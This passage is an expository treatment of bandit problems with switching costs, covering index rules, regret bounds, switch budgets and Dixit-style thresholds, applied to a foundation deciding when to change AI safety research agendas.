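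A discount factor of one half is very low for research, and in this example the index leads to the wrong choice only if K is between 0.48 and about 0.50. The problem is larger for a patient funder. Suppose the foundation again has β = 0.9 and K = 0.5, and the untested alternative still has a 20 percent chance of success. After a series of bad results, the incumbent has only a 5 percent chance, and one more year would settle whether it succeeds.

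The incumbent's score in use is 0.34 and the alternative's idle score is 0.41, so a foundation that followed the index would switch. Switching at once is worth 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Returning after a failure would add nothing, because re-entering the old incumbent would cost 0.5, which is all it is worth. Staying for one more year is worth 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.78. The foundation would therefore lose more than a quarter of a year's output by following the index. It would make the same mistake at any K between about 0.17 and 0.60 if the other numbers stayed the same.

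Adding two reliable agendas to this example shows why no other choice of scores would help. The table gives the best decision in four separate problems, all with β = 0.9 and K = 0.5. "Switching" allows returning later if that is worthwhile, and "staying" allows leaving an untested agenda after it fails.

| Agenda in use | Idle agenda | Staying is worth | Switching is worth | Best decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
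| Reliable, 0.38 a year | Reliable, 0.42 a year | 3.80 | 3.70 | Stay |
| Untested, 5 percent | Reliable, 0.42 a year | 3.66 | 3.70 | Switch |
| Untested, 5 percent | Untested, 20 percent | 1.78 | 1.50 | Stay |
| Reliable, 0.38 a year | Untested, 20 percent | 3.80 | 3.88 | Switch |

To get the first three decisions right, an index must give the reliable agenda in use the highest score, followed by the idle reliable agenda, the 5 percent agenda in use, and the idle 20 percent agenda. But the fourth decision requires the idle 20 percent agenda to score higher than the reliable agenda in use, so no index can get all four decisions right.

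The index rule can fail even without discounting. *Multi-token Markov Game with Switching Costs* (Li and Liu, 2021) adapts the argument to an undiscounted problem in which the player needs only one project to reach its goal and wants to spend as little as possible. In the paper's counterexample, each test of a project costs 0.01, and so does each switch. If the test goes well, finishing the project is free, and otherwise it costs 1. The test goes well with probability 1/5 for the current project and 3/5 for the alternative. The index measures cost here, so the rule picks the project with the lowest index, which is the alternative, at 0.04 against 0.05 for the current project. But the expected total cost is 0.348 if the player switches first and 0.346 if the player tests the current project first. This small difference is enough to rule out an optimal index.

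### What switching costs change in the Gittins theorem

The Gittins theorem requires that agendas stay frozen while idle. A switching cost violates this condition because once the foundation leaves an agenda, it must pay to restart that agenda. In the example above, the 5 percent agenda is worth 0.5 to a foundation already working on it and nothing to one that would have to pay 0.5 to restart it. The idle alternative doesn't lose value this way during a year's wait, so the foundation should use the incumbent first.

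Restless bandits are bandits whose arms can change while idle. *Some indexable families of restless bandit problems* credits José Niño-Mora with first suggesting that bandits with switching costs belong to this class, and calls the problem of switching costs "famously intractable". In the conversion Li and Liu describe, each abandoned arm gets a dummy copy of its state, and restarting from that copy incurs a cost. They also note that even finding an approximately optimal policy is computationally hard for restless bandits in general. Problems with switching costs can be easier than the general case.

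A choice about one option can depend on the others even without a switching cost. Scully and Terenin discuss a version of their box problem in which the player may take a box without opening it. Box A, which holds 14 with probability one half and costs 1 to open, is worth 7 unopened. If the player has nothing else, taking the box unopened is better, since opening it first reduces the expected payoff to 6. If the player already holds a prize worth 10, opening the box is better, because the player can keep the 10 if the box is empty. Opening is best when the prize in hand is worth between 2 and 12. A funder who could commit to an agenda with or without a pilot study would face the same problem, since the value of the pilot depends on what else the funder could support.

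*A more general Pandora's rule? (2015)* lists Banks and Sundaram's result among several limits on index rules. The Gittins theorem also requires an infinite horizon and work on only one arm at a time. A foundation that must spend its endowment by a fixed date, or that splits its budget between agendas, would therefore need more than an index even without switching costs.

### Costs that the foundation pays only once

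An index rule can still be optimal if the cost applies only to the first visit. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) solves the box problem that Scully and Terenin use as their example, in which the searcher pays to open each box but can return to an open one for free. Weitzman gives every closed box a reservation price, the sure prize that would make the searcher indifferent between taking it and opening the box. The best policy is to keep opening the closed box with the highest reservation price until the best prize found so far exceeds the reservation price of every box still closed.

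In Weitzman's own example, which is about research, a company wants a cheaper way to make a product and will use only one of two new technologies, alpha and omega. Developing alpha costs 15 and takes one period, and the savings will be either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Developing omega costs 20 and takes two periods, with a 20 percent chance of saving 240 and an 80 percent chance of saving nothing. The interest rate is 10 percent per period.

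Alpha is worth 55.5 on its own and omega only 19.7, but starting with omega is worth 56.3 and starting with alpha is worth 55.9. If omega fails, the company can still develop alpha, whereas a company that starts with alpha and saves 100 will never find out whether omega would have saved 240. Weitzman's formula gives omega a reservation price of about 58.0 and alpha one of about 55.8, which ranks them correctly without comparing plans.

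The formula can ignore the other boxes because opening a box permanently removes its fee. The fee therefore works like a negative reward in the first period, which the ordinary Gittins index can handle. If the foundation's entry cost of 0.5 were also paid only once, and the foundation could return to its incumbent for free, the untested agenda's index would be (2 − 0.5)/2.8 = 0.54, the same score found earlier for free return. Since this is above the incumbent's 0.5, the foundation should then try the untested agenda.

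A foundation could therefore sort its entry costs by whether it would have to pay them again when it goes back to an agenda. Software that it buys and keeps is a one-time cost, but if it has to rebuild a team each time it returns, the index is no longer reliable. Some costs fall in between, such as training that staff forget after a few years.

Weitzman warned that the rule "does not readily generalize". His model leaves out features such as research that one can abandon partway and projects that produce some reward before the search is over, both of which are normal for a research funder. The Gittins index allows for them when switching is free, but not when the funder must pay again each time it returns to a project.

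### Special cases in which an index survives repeated costs

Some problems with switching costs have enough structure for an index rule to work. *Optimality of index policies for stochastic scheduling with switching penalties* (Van Oyen, Pandelis and Teneketzis, 1992) studies a server that works through several queues of jobs, with no new jobs arriving. Moving between queues takes time or costs money. If all jobs in the same queue have the same probability distribution of service times, an index rule gives an optimal policy.

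If the penalty depends on which two queues the server switches between, an index policy isn't optimal in general, but a policy of exhaustive service is. The server finishes every job in a queue before it moves on, and since no new jobs arrive, it never has a reason to return. The closest equivalent in research would be a team with several fixed lists of routine experiments, which should finish one list before starting another. The model doesn't fit an agenda whose prospects change with each result, because a bad result can make the agenda worth leaving with much of the work undone.

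*Stationary Multi Choice Bandit Problems* gives another exception. If someone runs a fixed number of experiments at the same time, in a stationary problem with an unlimited supply of untried options, the Gittins index still describes the best choice even with switching costs. An employer with an endless supply of equally promising applicants is in roughly this position, since there is no reason to rehire someone who did badly when a new applicant is just as easy to bring in. But AI safety funders usually have a short list of agendas and few teams able to carry them out, so an agenda they dropped last year may well be the best one available when its replacement fails.

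### What the theorem leaves open

Banks and Sundaram proved that every index makes a mistake in some problem. They didn't show that an index is wrong in most problems, or how much a funder would lose by using one. The loss is 0.012 out of 0.592, or 2 percent, in their counterexample and 16 percent in the version with the foundation's numbers. Both examples were chosen to make the index fail, so neither estimates the typical loss. Li and Liu showed that when all switches cost the same, a simple index keeps the expected cost in their problem within a constant factor of the minimum. *A faster index algorithm and a computational study for bandits (2023)* covers the design of good index policies for discounted problems.

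The index still works for the foundation's original choice between a reliable incumbent and one untested agenda. With K = 0.5, the incumbent's score in use is 0.50 and the untested agenda's idle score is 0.41, so the index correctly ranks staying above switching. Both scores come from this kind of comparison, and they became unreliable only when the foundation used them to compare two untested agendas with each other.

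A best policy still exists, but it depends on the state of every agenda and on which one is in use, so the foundation has to consider them together. If there are only two agendas that a year's work would settle, it can write out the few sensible plans and compare their values, as in the examples above. With many agendas, there are far too many combinations to work through directly.

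## Decision rules that come close to optimal

When there are too many plans to compare one by one, a foundation needs a simpler rule. Some rules require a probability for every possible result. Others require none, but their guarantees mean little unless the foundation makes hundreds of decisions.

### One known and one unknown option

The best policy is easiest to find when the funder already knows what one of two options is worth. Kolonko and Benzing (1985), in *The Sequential Design of Bernoulli Experiments Including Switching Costs*, studied a fixed number of trials, each of which uses one of two experiments and either succeeds or fails. The experimenter knows the success rate of only one experiment and incurs a cost whenever they switch between the two. The aim is to maximize expected successes minus expected switching costs.

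The best policy keeps two properties that it has when switching is free. Under the "stopping rule", once the known experiment is the best choice, it remains the best choice for all remaining trials, because using it teaches the experimenter nothing new. Under "stay on a winner", if the unknown experiment is the best choice and the trial succeeds, it is also the best choice for the next trial. The experimenter therefore only has to work out how much failure to tolerate, and Kolonko and Benzing give a simple algorithm for this.

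Suppose a foundation has five grant rounds left. It is funding a new agenda that failed in its only round so far, and it could switch to an established one that succeeds in half of all rounds. If every success rate seemed equally likely at the start, the new agenda's estimated chance of success is now one third. Switching now yields an expected 2.5 − K successful rounds, where K is the switching cost in the same unit.

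The foundation can value another round on the new agenda by working backward from the last round. In that round, it should pay the switching cost K to leave only if the estimated chance of success is below 0.5 − K. This gives a value for every possible record with one round left. The foundation uses those to calculate the values with two rounds left, and so on back to the present. At K = 0.25, leaving now is worth 2.25 and another round is worth 2.18, so the foundation should leave. At K = 0.6, leaving now is worth 1.90 and another round is worth 1.93, so it should fund another round and leave if that round fails too. The two choices are worth the same at K = 0.5.

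An agenda with a long record may be close enough to a known option for this method to work, but more often the funder is unsure about both agendas.

### A continuation index and a switching index

For problems with several uncertain options, Asawa and Teneketzis proposed two indices per option in *Multi-armed Bandits with Switching Penalties* (1996). Niño-Mora (2007), in *Two-Stage Index Computation for Bandits with Switching Penalties I*, gives both formulas. The continuation index, for the agenda already in progress, is the ordinary Gittins index. The switching index, for an idle agenda, uses the same ratio but subtracts the entry cost from the expected reward. With all costs charged on entry,

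switching index = the largest possible value, over all stopping rules τ, of (E[r₀ + βr₁ + … + β^(τ−1) r(τ−1)] − K) / E[1 + β + … + β^(τ−1)].

The rule is to move only if some alternative's switching index is higher than the incumbent's continuation index. A cost of leaving, d, raises the continuation index by (1−β)d. At β = 0.9, the foundation's leaving cost of 0.15 would raise the index of its reliable incumbent from 0.50 to 0.515.

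The untested agenda with a 20 percent chance of success has a continuation index of 0.71. With an entry cost of K = 0.5, its switching index is 0.54, the same score it had earlier when returning to the incumbent was free. An entry cost lowers the index of a reliable agenda less, because the funder expects to keep the agenda and can spread the cost over more years. At the same entry cost, a reliable agenda that yields 0.6 a year has a switching index of 0.55. The untested agenda therefore ranks above the reliable one when switching is free, but below it when K = 0.5.

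Asawa and Teneketzis's main theorem, as Malekipirbazari (2025) describes it in *Optimizing sequential decision-making under risk*, is that staying is optimal whenever the rule based on these indices keeps the funder on the current agenda. Each index is computed from a best stopping point, such as the first failure. The funder has no reason to leave an agenda before it reaches that point, and so needs to reconsider only then.

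A recommendation to stay is more reliable than one to move. The switching index includes the cost of the first move but not of any later one, so it tends to overstate what an alternative is worth. The funder should stay if the alternative still ranks below the incumbent, but moving may still be wrong if it ranks above.

The table applies the rule to four earlier examples, all with K = 0.5. The third, Banks and Sundaram's counterexample, has β = 0.5, and the others have β = 0.9.

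| Agenda in use | Idle agenda | Continuation index | Switching index | Choice under the rule | Best choice | Loss from the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reliable, 0.5 a year | Untested, 20 percent | 0.50 | 0.54 | Switch | Stay | 5 percent |
| Untested, 5 percent | Untested, 20 percent | 0.34 | 0.54 | Switch | Stay for a year | 16 percent |
| Untested, 3/17 | Untested, 27/50 | 0.300 | 0.377 | Switch | Stay for a year | 2 percent |
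| Untested, 20 percent | Reliable, 0.5 a year | 0.71 | 0.45 | Stay | Stay | None |

In the counterexample, the alternative's switching index is (1.08 − 0.5)/1.54, or about 0.377.

For the foundation with a reliable incumbent, the error comes from leaving out the expected cost of returning. Adding it to the entry cost lowers the switching index to 0.41, and the foundation correctly stays. Without this correction, the foundation would wrongly move at any K between about 0.35 and 0.60. Malekipirbazari states a theorem that the index rule is optimal when one of two options is known, but this example shows that the theorem can fail when returning to the known option has a cost.

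The correction doesn't help when both agendas are untested, because the alternative still ranks above the incumbent. In that case, the funder should compare switching now with working on the incumbent for one more year and switching only if it fails. That comparison gives the right answer in both examples with two untested agendas.

### Average losses in simulations

To test the rule's average performance, Niño-Mora generated 100 random problems with two options. Each option had ten possible states, with random rewards between 0 and 1 and random probabilities of moving between states. Niño-Mora then varied the entry cost from 0 to 1 and β from 0.2 to 0.9, and calculated the best policy exactly for comparison.

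The average loss was always below 0.25 percent. It was largest at an entry cost of about 0.3 and disappeared when switching was free and when the cost reached about 0.9. At high costs, the best policy is to pick one option at the start and keep it, and the indices identify that option correctly. With three options of eight states each, the average loss stayed below 0.3 percent. In both sets of problems, it was less than 40 percent of the loss from the ordinary Gittins rule, which ignores switching costs. Losses grew with β, so patient funders should expect losses toward the upper end of these ranges.

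Mistakes do less harm in the random problems than in the choice of a research agenda. An option in these simulations keeps moving among good and bad states, so its long-run average is usually near 0.5, and a player who picks the wrong one doesn't lose much. An agenda may fail forever or succeed forever, which creates a larger gap between good and bad choices. The 5 percent loss in the foundation's example is therefore compatible with Niño-Mora's averages, and a foundation with only one such choice can't rely on other choices to average out the loss.

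The switching index takes little computation. Asawa and Teneketzis proposed calculating it together with the Gittins index by doubling the number of states, which takes eight times as much arithmetic as the Gittins index alone. Niño-Mora's method finds the Gittins index first, then adds the switching index with a small fraction of that effort. The saving matters for options with thousands of states, but a foundation that describes each agenda by a few levels of confidence can do either calculation in a spreadsheet.

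### When switching takes time

So far, K has included the cost of delay as a lump sum. Niño-Mora (2007), in *Two-Stage Index Computation for Bandits with Switching Penalties II*, treats delays separately. During a delay, the funder earns nothing but time still passes, so the delay reduces the numerator of the switching index and also adds to the time in the denominator. If φ is the discount over the delay (βᵈ for a delay of d years), R is the expected discounted reward once work begins, and D is the expected discounted time spent working, the switching index becomes the largest possible value of

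(φR − K) / ((1−φ)/(1−β) + φD),

where K now covers only the lump-sum costs.

The foundation estimated a six-month delay and lump-sum costs of 0.23. With φ = 0.949, the untested agenda's switching index is 0.53, almost the same as the 0.54 found by treating the delay and costs together as a lump sum of 0.5. That approximation was good enough here, but the foundation would have to recalculate the lump sum if the expected delay changed. If hiring and retraining took a full year, the index would be 0.45, and the foundation would stay with its reliable incumbent.

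Delays in leaving also favor the incumbent. If winding down an agenda takes time during which the funder can't start anything else, the funder divides the continuation index by the discount factor for that period. A six-month shutdown raises the incumbent's index from 0.50 to 0.53. The index grows without limit as the shutdown gets longer, because a funder who discounts the future has less and less to gain from what comes next.

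These results require rewards that are never negative, so the formula doesn't cover an agenda that could do harm, for example by spreading a dangerous capability. Starting such an agenda later could be a benefit because it would postpone the harm.

### Funders who dislike risk

All the rules above maximize expected output. Malekipirbazari adapts the two indices to a decision-maker who also wants to avoid bad outcomes. One way is to take the mean and subtract a fraction of the expected shortfall below it. For example, an untested agenda worth 10 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise has a mean of 2 and an expected shortfall of 1.6. A funder who puts a weight of one half on the shortfall therefore values the agenda at 2 − 0.8 = 1.2.

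Malekipirbazari tested the adapted rule on random problems with three options, using 1,000 problems for each combination of settings. When outcomes varied most, switching costs were high, and the decision-maker was patient and highly risk-averse, the adapted rule was optimal from 96 percent of starting states, compared with 74 percent for the ordinary switching index. The two rules are identical for a decision-maker with no aversion to risk. In that case, the share of states in which the rule was optimal fell by more than 6 percentage points as switching costs rose from zero to moderate, then recovered when they became high. Niño-Mora also found the largest losses at moderate switching costs.

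A foundation that provides a small part of a field's funding has little reason to use the risk-averse version, because if its agenda fails, the field still has the results of everyone else's. An organization that would have to close after a failure has more reason to use it, although it could instead count the closure as a loss in the ordinary calculation. Malekipirbazari notes that practitioners may find it hard to choose how much weight to give risk, and that errors in estimating switching costs can make the index much less effective.

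### Rules that need no probabilities

A funder may not trust any estimate of an agenda's chance of success. Much computer science research on bandits does not rely on such prior probabilities and looks for rules that keep regret small in the worst case. Regret is the reward a rule loses compared with always using the best single option. If it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, the average loss per round shrinks toward zero.

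The strictest version is the adversarial bandit, in which an opponent fixes every reward in advance, knowing the player's rule but not its random choices. For a funder, this means assuming nothing about how an agenda's value changes over time. When switching is free, the best achievable worst-case regret grows like √T. Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) proved in *Bandits with Switching Costs* that it grows like T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors, if each switch costs as much as the largest possible loss in one round. Ignoring constants, this switching cost raises regret from about 32 to 100 over a thousand rounds, and from 1,000 to 10,000 over a million.

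The proof uses two or more options whose losses rise and fall together by a random amount, with one option always better by a small gap, ε. The player sees only the loss from the option in use. While the player stays with one option, any change in its loss comes entirely from the shared movement and gives no information about which option is better, so the player can detect the gap only by switching.

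Dekel and colleagues generate the shared movement by starting each round's value from that of a particular earlier round and adding fresh noise. To find the earlier round, they write the round's number in binary and change the last 1 to 0, so round 180 builds on round 176. Each value then contains few enough noise steps to stay within the permitted range of losses, whereas an ordinary random walk would drift outside it. The player learns only a little from each switch, and can't average the movement away by spending a long time on each option, as would be possible if it were independent from round to round.

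Ignoring logarithmic factors, the player needs about 1/ε² switches to detect a gap of ε. If ε = T^(−1/3), the player must either make about T^(2/3) switches to find the better option or lose about εT, which is also T^(2/3), by failing to find it. With 1,000 rounds and a gap of 0.1, the player loses about 100 either way.

If the player can see every option's loss in each round, the extra regret disappears, and regret grows like √T even with switching costs. This matters for research funders because they can often read what other groups publish about agendas they don't fund. If better AI models raise the output of every agenda at once, a foundation that looks only at its own grantees can't tell whether its agenda has improved relative to the others. It can make that comparison without switching by following results elsewhere.

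### Acting in long blocks

A player who can't observe the other options can limit switching by dividing the T rounds into blocks of length B and keeping the same option throughout each block. The player then makes at most T/B switches. A standard rule applied to blocks instead of rounds has regret of about B × √(T/B), or √(TB), because a wrong choice lasts for B rounds. Longer blocks reduce switching but increase this regret. The number of switches and the regret balance when B is about T^(1/3), and both are then about T^(2/3). For a thousand rounds, that means 100 blocks of ten.

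This method is slightly worse than the best possible. In *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, Gan (2026) proved that, for a fixed number of options, the best worst-case regret is within a constant factor of (T/log T)^(2/3). Gan's rule switches between two options at a random time within each block. It gives more weight to observations close to the switch because the shared movement has had little time to change there, so more of the difference comes from the options themselves. The rule also temporarily tries another option, more often after a large loss.

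Gan's result disproves a claim by Rouyer, Seldin and Cesa-Bianchi (2021), in *An Algorithm for Stochastic and Adversarial Bandits with Switching Costs*, that their rule was optimal within a constant factor. But a research funder couldn't use Gan's weighting directly, because a new team is least productive in the months just after a change of agenda, and the model doesn't include this adjustment period.

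Switching costs matter much less when each option has a stable average reward and results vary randomly around it. A player can then group many trials of the same option together, so the number of switches can grow much more slowly than the amount of testing, and worst-case regret still grows like √T. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) covers a fixed set of options with success-or-failure rewards, and its main bound implies that optimal regret over a very long horizon doesn't depend on the switching cost. Amir, Azov and colleagues (2022), in *Better Best of Both Worlds Bounds for Bandits with Switching Costs*, give a single algorithm for players who don't know whether they face stable averages or an adversary. It keeps regret to about T^(2/3) against an adversary, and to about log T divided by the square of the gap when the gap between options is stable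 and large enough.

### A fixed budget of switches

A foundation's board may allow only two or three changes of direction in a decade, whatever the expected gain. *Phase Transitions in Bandits with Switching Constraints* (Simchi-Levi and Xu, 2019) studies this kind of hard limit on switches, assuming each option's average reward stays fixed. The table shows how the lowest achievable worst-case regret grows, ignoring logarithmic factors.

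| Switches allowed with two options | Switches allowed with three options | Growth of regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 or 1 | 0 to 2 | T |
| 2 | 3 or 4 | T^(2/3) |
| 3 | 5 or 6 | T^(4/7) |
| 4 | 7 or 8 | T^(8/15) |

With two options, a single switch lets the player try both but not return to the first if it was better. A second switch allows that return, so regret grows more slowly than T. With three options, the player needs two switches to try them all and a third to go back to the best. A fourth switch doesn't improve the growth rate, because another full round of testing takes two. The gains also shrink quickly, since even unlimited switching can't make regret grow more slowly than √T. The number of switches needed to come close to √T grows only like log log T, which is less than 3 for a million rounds.

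Simchi-Levi and Xu's simplest algorithm divides the rounds into phases. In each phase, the player uses every remaining option for an equal number of consecutive rounds, then drops those that are clearly worse than another. If the option in use survives, the next phase starts with it, which saves a switch. In the last phase, the player commits to the option with the best average so far. With two options, at most two switches and a thousand rounds, the player tests each option for about 63 rounds and then commits for the remaining 874.

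The order of the trials matters when switching costs differ between pairs of options. Simchi-Levi and Xu's extended algorithm finds the route that visits every option once at the lowest total switching cost, then follows it forward in one phase and backward in the next. A foundation with three neighboring technical agendas and one in policy would try the technical ones consecutively, so that each round of trials includes only one switch between technical work and policy.

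A fixed budget of switches gives no comparable protection in the adversarial case. Simchi-Levi and Xu cite Altschuler and Talwar's result that, for a fixed number of options, regret with S switches grows like T/√S. Four times as many switches would halve the regret, but any fixed number leaves it proportional to T. If an agenda's value can change at any time, a foundation that has used its last switch can no longer respond.

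Teymourian and Yang (2025), in *Simple fixes that accommodate switching costs in multi-armed bandits*, modify the upper confidence bound rule to limit switching. This is the kind of rule that best fitted the choices of the structural biology laboratories. If the player knows that the best option leads the others by at least δ, one modification uses a barrier of δ/2 to discourage switches for small advantages, and regret grows only logarithmically with T. A foundation that was sure the better agenda produced at least 0.2 more units a year would set the barrier at 0.1.

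The other modification needs no such knowledge. The player keeps one option throughout each interval, and the intervals lengthen so that the first n take up n² periods. Regret then grows like √T. With yearly periods, the first four intervals would last 1, 3, 5 and 7 years, and the foundation would reconsider its choice after years 1, 4, 9 and 16. Similar modifications to a "learning while doing" heuristic had weaker theoretical guarantees than those based on upper confidence bounds, but performed better in Teymourian and Yang's numerical tests.

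### Rules for a funder who makes few, large decisions

Rules based on regret are designed for players who make so many choices that early mistakes become a small part of the total. A foundation that reviews two agendas every quarter for ten years has only 40 rounds. With a budget of two switches, Simchi-Levi and Xu's formula would have it spend seven quarters on each agenda before choosing. The algorithm's confidence limits would then be about 1.8 on either side of each agenda's average, while the model assumes that two options' average rewards differ by at most 1. The foundation would choose the agenda with the better average, but its results couldn't meet the algorithm's own standard for showing that the other was worse.

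| Rule | What the funder must assume or estimate | What it guarantees | Use for a funder with few decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working backwards (Kolonko and Benzing) | One known success rate, and probabilities for the other option | The best policy | Good if one agenda has a long record |
| Two indices (Asawa and Teneketzis) | Probabilities for each agenda, K and β | Staying is right whenever the rule keeps the incumbent | A good first test, but check any switch |
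| Risk-averse indices (Malekipirbazari) | The same, and a weight on risk | None in general, though simulated losses are small | Mainly for an organization that one failure could close |
| Trials in phases (Simchi-Levi and Xu) | Stable average rewards | Slow growth of regret with a fixed number of switches | Too few rounds, but a reason to save a switch for returning |
| Barriers or longer intervals (Teymourian and Yang) | Stable average rewards, and a minimum gap for barriers | Slow growth of regret | A possible schedule for reviews |
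| Long blocks (Dekel and colleagues; Gan) | Nothing about how rewards change | The slowest possible growth of worst-case regret, or close to it | Too few rounds |

The two indices suit such a funder better, even though the probabilities behind them are rough. To use them, the funder has to state how likely each agenda is to succeed and what it would learn from another year, and others can then challenge those estimates. If the incumbent's continuation index exceeds every alternative's switching index across the plausible range of estimates, the funder can stay without comparing more complicated plans.

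If an alternative ranks higher, the funder should add the expected cost of returning and check again. If it still ranks higher, the funder should compare switching immediately with switching after the incumbent's next informative result. For a small number of agendas, the funder can compare all the plans directly. With three untested agendas that each need a year, a plan is an order in which to try one, two or all three, which gives fifteen plans. When evidence arrives gradually, the number of plans grows too fast to compare them all, and a threshold on the funder's belief is easier to use.

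## How wide the band of inaction should be

When results arrive gradually, a foundation has to decide how far ahead an alternative agenda must be to justify the cost of switching. Economists solved a similar problem for firms deciding when to enter and leave markets, and the same method gives a threshold for choosing between two agendas.

### Dixit's two trigger prices

*Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) models a firm that pays a fixed sum to enter a market. If the firm leaves, it loses that investment and must pay again to return. The price of its product follows a random walk, so each percentage change is independent of earlier ones. The firm can see the price whether or not it is producing.

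In the central case, operating costs are 1 a year, entry costs 4, the interest rate is 2.5 percent, and the price typically changes by 10 percent a year, with no trend up or down. A firm that expected the price never to change would enter at any price above 1.1, which covers the operating cost plus 0.1 a year in interest on the entry cost. It would leave at any price below 1. When the future price is uncertain, the firm should enter only when the price reaches 1.47 and leave only when it falls to 0.77. At any price in between, an active firm stays in the market and an idle firm stays out.

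Dixit treats an idle firm and an active firm as call options on each other. A call option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a set price. An idle firm has the right to become active by paying 4. If it enters at 1.2 and the price then drops below 1, it has spent 4 on a business that loses money. By waiting, it gives up a small profit now but can still enter if the price keeps rising. An active firm at a price of 0.8 loses 0.2 a year, twice the interest on the entry cost. It should stay despite the loss because the price may recover, and coming back after leaving would cost another 4.

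The entry and exit triggers stay well apart even when entry is cheap. With an entry cost of 0.4, a tenth of that in the central case, a firm that ignored uncertainty would enter at 1.01. The best policy is to enter at about 1.17, 15 percent higher, and to leave at about 0.87, 13 percent below the operating cost. In the central case the gaps are 33 and 23 percent, so cutting the entry cost by 90 percent only roughly halves them.

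Real firms seem to behave somewhat like this. *Investment and Hysteresis* (Dixit, 1992) notes that firms wait until prices are well above long-run average cost before they invest, and absorb operating losses for long periods before they close. The model is one explanation, but managers who are slow to admit a mistake would also stay too long.

### A threshold for two agendas

To apply Dixit's model to a foundation, replace the price with the alternative's lead, y. This is the foundation's current estimate of the alternative's yearly output minus the incumbent's. Suppose y follows a random walk with volatility σ, the standard deviation of its change over one year. Switching in either direction costs K. The discount rate r is 0.1, so one unit a year forever is again worth 10.

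Since the two directions are alike, the best rule is to switch whenever the idle agenda leads by some amount h. The band of inaction then runs from −h to h. To find h, let g(y) be the value of being free to switch, over and above the value of keeping the current agenda forever. This freedom produces no output while the foundation stays where it is, so its value today must equal the discounted average of its value a moment later. For a random walk, that condition is

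r g(y) = ½σ² g″(y),

where g″ measures how sharply g curves upward. The solution that shrinks to zero as the alternative falls far behind is g(y) = M e^(λy), with λ = √(2r)/σ.

When the lead reaches h, the foundation moves. It gains h a year, worth h/r because the random walk has no trend, and pays K. It also keeps the freedom to move back, but the idle agenda is now the one that is behind, so that freedom is worth g(−h). Therefore

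M e^(λh) = h/r − K + M e^(−λh), which gives M = (h/r − K) / (e^(λh) − e^(−λh)).

M is the value of being able to switch when the two agendas look equally good. The best h is the one that makes M largest, and setting the derivative to zero gives

λh − tanh(λh) = λrK,

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, a standard spreadsheet function. With σ = 0.3 and K = 0.5, h is about 0.43. A foundation whose incumbent yields 0.5 a year should therefore move when its estimate for the alternative reaches 0.93.

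If the foundation ignored future changes, it would move at h = rK = 0.05, the margin found earlier for two reliable agendas. But at that threshold M is zero, so the foundation would do no better than if it could never switch. It would move very often, and the gain from each move would only just cover the switching cost. The table shows the results for other thresholds, with the same σ, r and K.

| Lead at which the foundation moves | Value of being able to switch, in years of output | Time by which the chance of having moved back is 50 percent |
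| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0 | 3 months |
| 0.10 | 1.67 | 1 year |
| 0.20 | 2.48 | 4 years |
| 0.43 | 2.77 | 18 years |
| 0.80 | 2.51 | 62 years |

Any threshold between about 0.2 and 0.8 captures roughly 90 percent of the maximum value, so a foundation can be quite wrong about σ or K without losing much. Making the band far too narrow is the more serious mistake, because at a threshold of 0.1 the foundation keeps only 60 percent of the value.

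### The cube-root rule

If λh is small, λh − tanh(λh) is close to (λh)³/3, and the equation simplifies to

h ≈ (3Kσ²/2)^(1/3).

In the example, this approximation gives a threshold of 0.41, close to the exact 0.43. Because of the cube root, cutting K to an eighth only halves the band. With K = 0.0625 instead of 0.50, the exact threshold is 0.21. In the earlier estimate, AI agents reduced K from 0.50 to 0.41, which would lower the threshold only from 0.43 to 0.40.

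The cube root comes from a trade-off between two losses. Doubling h halves the frequency of switches, so the loss from switching costs is proportional to Kσ²/(2h). Doubling h also quadruples the output lost by being on the worse agenda, because the foundation tolerates gaps up to twice as large, and for longer. That loss is proportional to h²/6, and the sum of the two is smallest when h³ = 3Kσ²/2. The discount rate does not appear in the approximation, and it makes little difference in the exact formula here. Halving r to 0.05 changes h only from 0.43 to 0.42, although it halves the threshold of a foundation that ignores future changes.

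Dixit (1991), in *Analytical Approximations in Models of Hysteresis*, derived explicit approximations for two other problems, investment and menu costs (a firm's costs of changing its prices). The thresholds in both usually have to be found numerically. The approximations help explain why even slight irreversibility matters. In the menu-cost model, hysteresis was about a hundred times larger than under the assumptions of Akerlof and Yellen or of Mankiw.

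Research on financial trading supports the same rule. *Optimal Trading with Linear Costs* (2012) considers a trader who predicts the return on one asset, pays for each trade in proportion to its size, and has a strict limit on the position. The best strategy is to hold the largest permitted bet on either a rise or a fall, and to switch between them only when the prediction passes a threshold. These two positions correspond to the foundation's two agendas. *Optimal multi-asset trading with linear costs* (2019) reports that the threshold grows with the cube root of the trading cost. It also warns against trading whenever the prediction exceeds the cost. That strategy makes some money in the model, but it doesn't account for how today's trade affects later trades and their costs.

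### Choosing a value for volatility

The threshold depends more on σ than on K. In the cube-root formula, doubling K widens the band by 26 percent and doubling σ widens it by 59 percent. The table gives exact values of h at r = 0.1.

| Volatility of the lead, σ | K = 0.1 | K = 0.5 | K = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
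| Ignoring future changes | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

A foundation can get a rough σ from its own past assessments. Suppose that in five annual reviews it put the alternative's lead at 0.1, 0.4, 0.2, −0.2 and 0.1. The changes are 0.3, −0.2, −0.4 and 0.3. Squaring them, averaging and taking the square root gives a σ of 0.31. Four changes are too few for a precise figure, but a rough one will often do because the value of switching has a flat peak.

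Careless assessments make the estimate of σ too high, because reviewers' scores change from year to year even when the agendas' prospects don't. The foundation would then wait for a larger lead than it should before switching. To estimate how much of the change in scores is error, it could have two people assess the agendas separately each year and measure how much they disagree.

The random walk also has no upper limit, while an agenda that works yields 1 unit a year by definition. In the example, the foundation switches when its estimate for the alternative reaches 0.93, which leaves the estimate little room to rise. The formula is therefore least reliable near certainty and suits agendas whose output could rise well beyond the present level.

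### Where the news comes from

The formula assumes that the lead keeps changing no matter which agenda the foundation funds. This is reasonable if other groups work on both agendas and publish their results. The foundation can then stay with its incumbent and watch the alternative, which is why waiting has value.

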